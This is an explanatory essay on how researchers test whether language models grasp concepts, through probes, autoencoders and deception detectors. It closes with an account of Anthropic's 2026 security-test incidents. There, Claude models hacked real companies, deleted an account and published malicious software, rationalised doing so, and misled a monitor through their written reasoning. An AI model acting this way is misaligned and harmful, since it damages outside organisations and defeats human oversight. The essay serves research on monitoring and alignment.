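A developer might ask the assistant to define "suitable for a baby" and take a good definition as proof that it understands the concept. This is usually reasonable with people, because someone who can explain a concept can normally use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this also holds for models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, write and edit examples of each.

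The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified examples a little more than half as often as random guessing would have. GPT-4o, for instance, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't. Models also sometimes rejected their own examples of a concept.

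Some of these failures may be due more to a lack of skill than to a different concept. Rhyme may be especially difficult for a language model because it processes pieces of written words rather than sounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But Claude Haiku 4.5's judgments about sums show that a newer model can also apply what it knows under one wording but not another. A model's ability to define a concept is therefore only limited evidence that it can use the concept.

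### When a concept is missing

People's own concepts can also be incomplete. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who goes down into the Earth can get closer to both at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth. The paper calls a concept frustrating if it affects the task and produces relations among the known concepts that contradict what people expect.

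To measure this, they compare the direction in a model's activity that corresponds to each human concept with features that a second network finds in the activity without human labels. Each similarity lies between −1 and 1. They give more weight to the parts of the activity that change the model's answer in uncertain cases. Suppose that the two distances have a similarity of −0.8 to each other, and that an unlabelled feature has similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to them. The feature moves against both distances, which would lead one to expect the distances to move together, but they move in opposite directions. In general, the trio is frustrated when the sign of the known concepts' similarity differs from the sign of

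(similarity of feature to first concept) × (similarity of feature to second concept)

The size of this product, here 0.30, is the strength of the contradiction. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers find the feature with the strongest contradiction, then average these strengths over all pairs.

In 50 simulations, the measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one. An ordinary similarity measure that ignored the task did not distinguish the two. The researchers also generated 600 artificial datasets and trained models that could use only the known concepts to answer. These models were less accurate when a missing concept contradicted the known ones than when it reinforced them. Models that could use anything in the data did about equally well in both cases, so the contradiction had not made the task harder.

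Parisini and colleagues then tried two real tasks, recognising sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. In the sarcasm task, positive and negative sentiment were the known concepts and intensity of feeling was the missing one. Adding the missing concept made the known ones less frustrated in both tasks, but the results only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers had also chosen trios they knew were contradictory, so the tests don't show that the measure would reveal a concept nobody had thought of. If it did, people would still have to work out what the concept was and name it, which a later section discusses.

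### Which concepts agree best

This evidence suggests that people and models agree most on broad categories of physical things. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how language models organise concepts and their attributes, and found a better fit for animals, plants and food than for events and cognition. The paper conjectures that this is because people describe physical things by concrete attributes such as shape and habitat, whereas abstract concepts depend more on the situation. Agreement also seems weaker on finer distinctions within a category, and there is good reason to expect it to be weakest where a concept depends on human bodies, instincts or institutions. For example, the travel assistant's concept of a suitcase is probably much closer to the developer's than its concept of a reasonable journey.

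Agreement on ordinary cases is poor evidence of agreement on unusual ones when the ordinary cases offer few alternatives. Koepke and colleagues found a modest overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and those in a language model, but it nearly vanished when there were millions of items to choose from. Likewise, agreement on the London bookings is weak evidence of agreement on a trip with a baby.

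*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind, the disjunction problem. If a pattern in a mind responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, it could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". Measures of similarity between representations can't distinguish these two cases. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. For the travel assistant, that means finding out whether the pattern that responds to good trips also responds to an overnight wait with a baby, and whether the assistant uses that pattern when choosing the flight.

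## How can anyone find out which concept a model uses?

Several concepts fit the results of behavioral tests such as SURF's searches, so a developer may also want to examine the travel assistant's internal workings. That might reveal whether it distinguishes a comfortable trip from a cheap one before anyone asks it to book a trip for a baby.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines what such a developer is looking for by comparing two routes to an answer. The first runs an itinerary through the model and translates the result into human terms. The second translates the itinerary into human terms first and has a person judge it. The model is fully interpretable to that person if both routes lead to the same answer for every possible input. Nobody can check this directly, because an input with only 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰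 versions, so the practical methods all take shortcuts.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, and the simplest kind is linear. To build one for comfort, the developer gives the assistant several hundred itineraries and records the vector at one layer each time. Reviewers label each itinerary 1 for comfortable or 0 for miserable. A program fits the probe to most of these vectors, and the developer tests it on the rest. The probe calculates

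P(comfortable) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the model's vector and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product *w* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The number *b* shifts the total, and σ turns it into a probability. The assistant's own weights do not change.

In an invented example, a comfortable itinerary produces the vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and a miserable one produces (0.1, 0.8, 0.4). The probe starts with weights of zero, so it gives both a probability of 50%. Each training step adds (label − probability) × *h* to the weights for each example. The first step adds half of the first vector and subtracts half of the second, which gives *w* = (0.4, −0.3, 0). After many steps, *w* might be (4, −3, 0) and *b* might be −0.5. The two itineraries then get totals of 2.5 and −2.5, which convert to probabilities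 of 92% and 8%. A held-out itinerary with the vector (0.6, 0.5, 0.7) gets a total of 0.4, which converts to 60%.

The third number was the same in both training examples, so the probe does not use it. If the assistant encodes the presence of a baby in that number, this probe will not detect it.

Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 means the probe ranks every negative case above every positive one.

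### Ruling out memorisation

A probe can do well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they invented a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random part of speech. "Dog" might be a preposition wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined

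selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's advantage of 0.1 points on the real task may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the extra layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

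Selectivity also affected which layer of ELMo seemed to represent grammar better. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer may simply make each word easier to recognise.

The travel developer could give each route a random verdict, such as "comfortable" for London to Frankfurt, and train the probe on those verdicts. If the probe learns them almost as easily as it learns the reviewers' labels, it may be recognising individual routes. This result, called low selectivity, doesn't prove that, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it leaves open whether the probe used the relevant information or a spurious feature.

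The control itself can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method got 74.48% of the randomly assigned part-of-speech labels right, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with a random task. A representation that makes a word easy to identify also makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to it.

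More recent controls target the specific shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a piece of activity from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activity from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the activity's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among pieces of activity from the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

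### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers, as Laubrock found for negated statements in several base models. To test whether a model uses a direction *d*, scaled to a length of 1, researchers can remove it from the activity with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) × *d*

In the example, *d* is (0.8, −0.6, 0). For the comfortable itinerary, *h* · *d* is 0.6, so subtracting 0.6*d* changes its vector to (0.42, 0.56, 0.4). The probe then gives every itinerary the same total, so it no longer separates good trips from bad ones. If the assistant still books the same flights, it probably wasn't relying on that direction alone. Researchers can also add a multiple of *d*, which is known as steering, to see whether the assistant starts to treat bad trips as good ones.

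In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions that separate true statements from false ones. They used 1,024 factual questions and compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and to a plausible wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds in favour of the right answer by about 5% on average. A general direction, which detected truth across many kinds of statement, lowered them by about 7%. A direction might therefore help a monitor detect truth without helping to make the model truthful. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction combines several specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Their factual questions may also have favoured directions learned from facts.

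When an intervention has no effect, the model may still be using the information from elsewhere in the network. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another that each separated true from false fairly well in every kind of data they tried, so removing one would leave four others. A large effect can also mislead, because a strong intervention may put the network into a state that no real input would produce. For the travel assistant, it would help to find that the change affects comfort but not dates or destinations.

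### When a probe finds a correlate

A probe can learn a shortcut just as the model can. A probe for comfort that the developer trains on the London itineraries may detect directness instead. The developer can check by testing the probe on itineraries that are direct or comfortable but not both, such as a direct flight at four in the morning and a pleasant journey with one short stop.

Probes for truth and lying have made many mistakes of this kind. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier probes that responded to negation, writing style, how probable a text was, or scenarios about deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) traced probes' failures on unfamiliar styles to training data that were too narrow. Probes trained on more varied styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles absent from their training data, for both a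 small and a larger model.

A deception probe might also be detecting prompt length, because prompts that ask for a lie tend to be longer. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one family of models also worked on two other families, and that probes transferred between languages. The researchers then added neutral filler to the honest prompts, raising their average length from 42.8 tokens to 72.9, the average for the lying prompts. The probes still transferred between languages, but they transferred less reliably between model families.

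### Looking for truth without labels

Labels for truth come from people, who may be wrong or may not know the answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

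The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records a vector for each and subtracts the average "Yes" vector or the average "No" vector, to reduce the effect of the word itself. A probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". The program adjusts the probe to minimise

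loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first part of the loss penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 50%, so the second part rewards confidence. The total loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

Across ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe on its activity stayed above 80%. The probe evidently used information that the misleading examples hadn't disturbed.

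The probe might not have found the model's knowledge, though. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. Its probabilities would always be confident and add up to 1, so its loss would be zero even though it ignores the answer. The proof doesn't establish that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether it does.

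Researchers gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. At the end of each prompt they put either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods no longer did better than chance at classifying the reviews. Two simpler methods had learned to detect which word was added, and contrast-consistent search often did the same, depending on its random starting point. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of each review, and the methods learned her opinion.

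In a third experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice deliberately misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. The final question didn't give her answer, but almost half of the probes found by contrast-consistent search still predicted what she would have said about companies, while the simpler methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model's activity. They expect more sophisticated consistency tests to have similar trouble, since representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and a person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent. But they caution that their probes may not have found Alice's beliefs as such. In the film experiment, for example, a probe may have detected whether her stated verdict matched the last word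 of the prompt.

A probe trained with labels did well in all of these experiments. But researchers can label what is true more easily than what the model represents as true.

### Truth probes in unfamiliar situations

Correct labels can fit more than one concept, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows with a small game. A prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true number always matches the answer the game prescribes, so the probe could be detecting either. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe that perfectly detects the prescribed answer would get every question about the truth wrong.

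Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival in the test. At the model's final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, but probes trained on both scored 1.000 on the same activity. The second set of probes had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the number from the prompt, but the information was still present. A developer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

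Ying and colleagues tested probes in Llama-3.3-70B on a wider range of statements, which were true or false by definition, fact, logic, ethics or within a work of fiction. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. They then created sycophantic lies by asking the model science questions twice. The second time, a user who claimed expertise gave a preferred answer, and the researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to it. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth were little better than chance at detecting these lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

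A probe trained on all the kinds together also detected the sycophantic lies. So a direction that covers all of them existed, but training on one kind at a time had not found it. Post-training seems to have made the problem worse. A probe trained on the simpler statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the post-trained version.

Ying and colleagues could explain almost all of the variation in transfer by comparing the probes' directions:

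similarity = *w*ᴬ · Σ*w*ᴮ / √[(*w*ᴬ · Σ*w*ᴬ) × (*w*ᴮ · Σ*w*ᴮ)]

Here *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ are the weights of two probes, and Σ describes how the model's activity varies in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' totals on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation, compared with 56% for a measure that ignored Σ. But a developer can calculate it only after training a probe on the new kind of lie, so it can't be used to anticipate problems with kinds of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

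Al Zami and colleagues studied a case in which a lie and an honest answer can have identical wording. When asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, a model under pressure may say "I do not know the answer." This is a lie if the model has answered the question correctly before. In the benchmark they used, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B, without using any of the model's internal activity. A detector could therefore score well just by spotting denials.

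Researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence. One approach took a model's average activity when playing deceptive characters and subtracted its average when playing honest ones. In Llama and Qwen, the resulting directions told the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions could, and they did clearly better only in Mistral. On these questions, the directions had mostly been detecting the wording.

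In another approach, Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer, where it was a lie, and 60 that nobody could, where it was honest. They then took the difference in the model's average activity between the two sets. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. The two sets of questions also differed enough in subject and form that a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. A more closely matched set reduced this to 86%, and the direction built from it still passed the tests the researchers had set in advance. They also tested six detectors at a strict cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies in any model.

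### What the model knows and what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general version of these difficulties for much more capable systems. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and people choose the action whose predicted video looks best. But a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video could then look perfect while the AI's internal activity contains the information that the diamond is gone.

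The developers would like to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the AI's activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand. Two different reporters would give those answers and have a training loss of zero. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator, which translates what the AI knows, and the human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree when the video would fool a person, but the developers would also label those cases wrongly.

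*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that reports on the weather. Its developers can check the rainfall and temperature but never observe whether the sun was shining, so their feedback can't directly reward a truthful answer about sunshine, even if the model has a good estimate of it.

Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies and looked for a situation in which each would fail. One remedy is to help the people who label the data, for example with other AI systems, so that they understand harder cases. But the reporter could simulate these better-informed people, and it would still go wrong wherever the AI it reports on knew more than they did.

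Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, on the assumption that translating is simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the AI organises its knowledge so differently from people that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness. Translating might take a lot of computation, while an AI that already predicts people's reactions has done much of the computation needed to simulate a person.

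Requiring consistent answers helps if the simulator contradicts itself, but the simulator could imitate someone whose beliefs are consistent, just as a probe could pick up Alice's beliefs. These arguments show only that a method could produce the wrong reporter. Whether training produces one depends on the network's inductive bias. Ordinary labelled probes have often worked well where people can check the answers.

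A newer proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. After training, developers would ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The training might teach the model a trend that continues beyond the best evaluator available. But a model that had learned to predict what increasingly well-informed people believe would give the same answers during training. Jayabahu could separate his two labels by adding rivals because he knew the secret number, but nobody could do the same for a vault when the camera misled everyone.

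### Tools that start without a concept

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. Reis and La Cava note that methods of this sort are mostly limited to known concepts. Examining single units in the network rarely helps, because one unit often takes part in representing several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these overlapping patterns. It converts each of the model's vectors into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In simplified form,

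*f* = max(0, *Ah* + *a*), *h*′ = *Bf* + *b*

loss = |*h* − *h*′|² + λ × Σ*f*

The entries of *f* are called features. The first part of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt vector *h*′, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature, scaled by λ. Training sets the numbers in *A*, *B*, *a* and *b*. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "long wait at an airport". They can also turn a feature up or down to see how it affects the model.

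A feature's name is a person's guess at what the texts that strongly activate it have in common, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any concept learned from examples. If all those texts describe an overnight wait in Frankfurt, the feature could stand for waiting, night or Frankfurt. The rebuilt vector also leaves out part of the original, and that part might matter to the model's decision.

The penalty on active features can also distort the list. Suppose the model represents "young child" and "needs a cot" by two directions at right angles, both of length 1, and an itinerary contains both. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature for the combination would incur only about 1.41λ, because the diagonal has length 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a feature for the combination, and its "young child" feature is then inactive in those cases. A developer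 who relied on that feature to find trips with babies would miss some of them. Researchers call this feature absorption. A longer list may also split one concept into many narrow features, so the number of concepts the method finds depends partly on the length of the list.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoders may still be more useful for suggesting concepts nobody had thought of than for detecting ones developers can already label.

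A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary text in place of the list of features. One language model writes a description of a vector, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. A developer can read that the activity concerns "a long overnight wait with an infant". But training rewards the accuracy of the rebuilt vector and does not directly check whether each statement in the description is true. A mostly accurate description can therefore include a plausible invention that does little harm to the rebuilt vector. The two models might also come to use a phrase in a way that helps rebuild the vector but misleads a human reader. A developer can change one statement and see whether the rebuilt vector becomes less accurate. The developer still has to intervene in the travel assistant itself to find out whether it uses the information.

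### Judging a goal by behaviour and by beliefs

Internal evidence can also change how a developer interprets a mistake. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined such evidence with behavioural tests of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model had to move step by step through a maze to a goal square. The researchers gave it the whole maze as text, so they could compare each step with the shortest route.

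The model did worse in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on an accidental feature, such as the goal usually being on the right. It also fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps in that maze were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

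The model might have taken a wrong step because it was pursuing something else or because it had a wrong idea of where things were. To distinguish these, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity just before it began its written reasoning. In mazes of 11 by 11 squares, a linear probe identified 39.1% of squares correctly and a small neural network 75.7%. The neural network's higher score may partly reflect memorisation, since Hewitt and Liang's larger probes could memorise a lot. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

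Arghal and colleagues then checked whether each step was the best available on the reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% were. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many mistakes therefore look like sensible moves by an agent with a poor map. The 57.9% figure probably overstates this somewhat, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be best, so some mistakes will match even an inaccurate map by chance. The steps also matched the real maze slightly better than they matched the reconstructed one.

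The researchers could not confirm that the model was using the map. When they copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place, the model's choices changed only if they copied every layer at once. Changing a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, did not change its choices. After the model had reasoned in writing, the map was also harder to read, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move was easier to predict from the activity.

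A developer could ask the same question about the booking with the baby. The assistant may have misread the arrival date and mistaken the nine-hour wait for a short one, in which case its concept of a good trip might be fine. If its activity encodes both the baby and the nine-hour night in a terminal, but changing either one doesn't affect the booking, the assistant probably had both facts and chose by the fare.

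## Did the models in Anthropic's 2026 security tests misunderstand their task or disregard its limits?

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests, and Anthropic had to work out why. A more accurate prompt might have prevented the harm if the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, but it might not be enough if they had good evidence that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

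The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret called the flag. Anthropic uses them to measure how well a model can hack, so it ran them without the safeguards it adds to released products. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and later found a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

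### What the prompts stated and what the models assumed

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. That omission would have done little harm in a sealed environment, where there was nothing real to attack, so the omission and the false statement about internet access were dangerous only in combination.

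Each model filled the gap with an assumption of its own:

| Model | What it took for granted | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target was part of the exercise | It lost access to the company's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines belonged to other contestants | It recognised a real company and stopped |
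| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | An outside organisation's machine was part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

Opus 4.7 copied the real company's user records and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The other two models each got into a system unrelated to the test.

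Two of the models also could no longer complete their tasks. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the exercise, but the developers had evidently not planned for a model to stop early, and the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

### The first diagnosis

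In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told to attack something and had been told, incorrectly, that they could not reach the internet. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target would not by itself have revealed the mistake. Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation, and found no sign that any of them had pursued a goal of its own.

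According to the July report, Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then returned to the idea that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped without being told to. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. It also thought Mythos 5 had gone too far, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

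This diagnosis relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly called its environment a simulation, and Anthropic took those statements as evidence of what the model believed.

### Evidence against an honest mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the diagnosis on 9 September. The company admitted that it had made too strong a claim about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify their actions, and to recklessness, in which they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5, which in July had seemed more confused than Opus 4.7, was now the most worrying case.

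The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this about only three outputs, about 1% of the total. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed whether the system was real for the other 27%.

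Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs. But the copies were answering a direct question and had not seen the false statement in the prompt. A model that had seen it and trusted its developer should need more evidence to conclude that it was on the real internet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such a model starts with a 1% probability of being on the real internet, and that each new sign is twice as likely there as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, the probability is 56%. The signs were not fully independent, since a replica good enough to produce one would probably produce others. Still, the prompt is a better explanation for why the model discounted the first few signs than for why it kept doing so for more than 1,800 actions.

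Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, around the 70th action, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package went public, although the evidence as a whole pointed to a real system. It rose to about 40% after the software running the test condensed the earlier record for the second time to save space. Removing some of the model's own text may have weakened its belief that it wasn't affecting real systems, but the figure fell the first time the software did this.

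The answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary answers and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note. In one replay, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When researchers challenged such admissions, the model withdrew them in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

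### Changing the belief and watching the actions

If Mythos 5 had been acting on a mistaken belief, correcting that belief should have changed its actions. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding output to include signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

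Mythos 5 changed course only when it was told unambiguously that its target was real. When an added line said that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. So it did matter to the model's behavior whether its targets were real, but the model seems to have treated any doubt about that as permission to continue.

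A cautious agent would not do this. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* took a detour around lava because there was a 10% chance that lava was harmful. Mythos 5 could also have avoided the risk easily, by stopping and reporting that it could not solve the exercise safely. Its behaviour was therefore reckless even if its stated 5% was an honest estimate. This part of the September diagnosis does not depend on knowing what the model believed.

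Another experiment supplied what the prompt had left out. The researchers added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The effect depended on where they put it:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
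| No reminder | 0% |

The 90% figure suggests that the missing rule mattered a great deal, but if that had been the only problem, the model should also have followed the rule three turns later. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already started. The replays may exaggerate this effect, because a model that sees a record of itself carrying on after a reminder might infer that the reminder does not apply to what it is doing.

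Later tests, in which Anthropic deliberately left a weakness in the sealed environment, also suggest that rules help but don't fully solve the problem. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, explaining the environment and stating six rules made models cross its boundary 68 to 96% less often, but Mythos 5 still crossed it in nearly a quarter of cases.

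Relying on a model's explanations can also weaken supervision. Anthropic tested whether one of its automatic monitors, a language model that reads records of other models' work, would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

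### What the internal activity adds

To look for doubts that Mythos 5 might have had but not written down, the researchers used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in words but can include plausible but false details. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. The surrounding text contained no such language, so the autoencoder could not have picked it up from there.

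A second tool measured how closely the activity resembled the activity that normally precedes a given word. Scores for words of uncertainty such as "probably" were slightly elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, and a less worrying explanation also fits them. When a model opens a genuine payment page, its internal activity may well encode that the page looks genuine. It would encode the same thing in a perfect simulation, where the model would be right to call the page simulated. The 44 cases would be more informative if the researchers knew how often the same signal appears in runs where everything is simulated.

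The signs of rationalisation are even harder to interpret. When Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless, 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) produced a stable signal of rationalisation, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was arguing in its text that its situation was simulated, and that it probably would have continued, so the description may only summarise what the model wrote.

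The replays are stronger evidence because they measure what the model does after a change. But when a replay starts from a record that already contains harmful actions, the model may partly be continuing that pattern. Anthropic's researchers say they still trust written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because they have more experience interpreting them. Language models did much of the scoring, and the company is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

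### The models that assumed something else

The evidence supports a different explanation for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real. When researchers inserted questions into the transcript, the model said the target was real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. It thought the organisers had most likely made an arrangement with a real company. When the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far.

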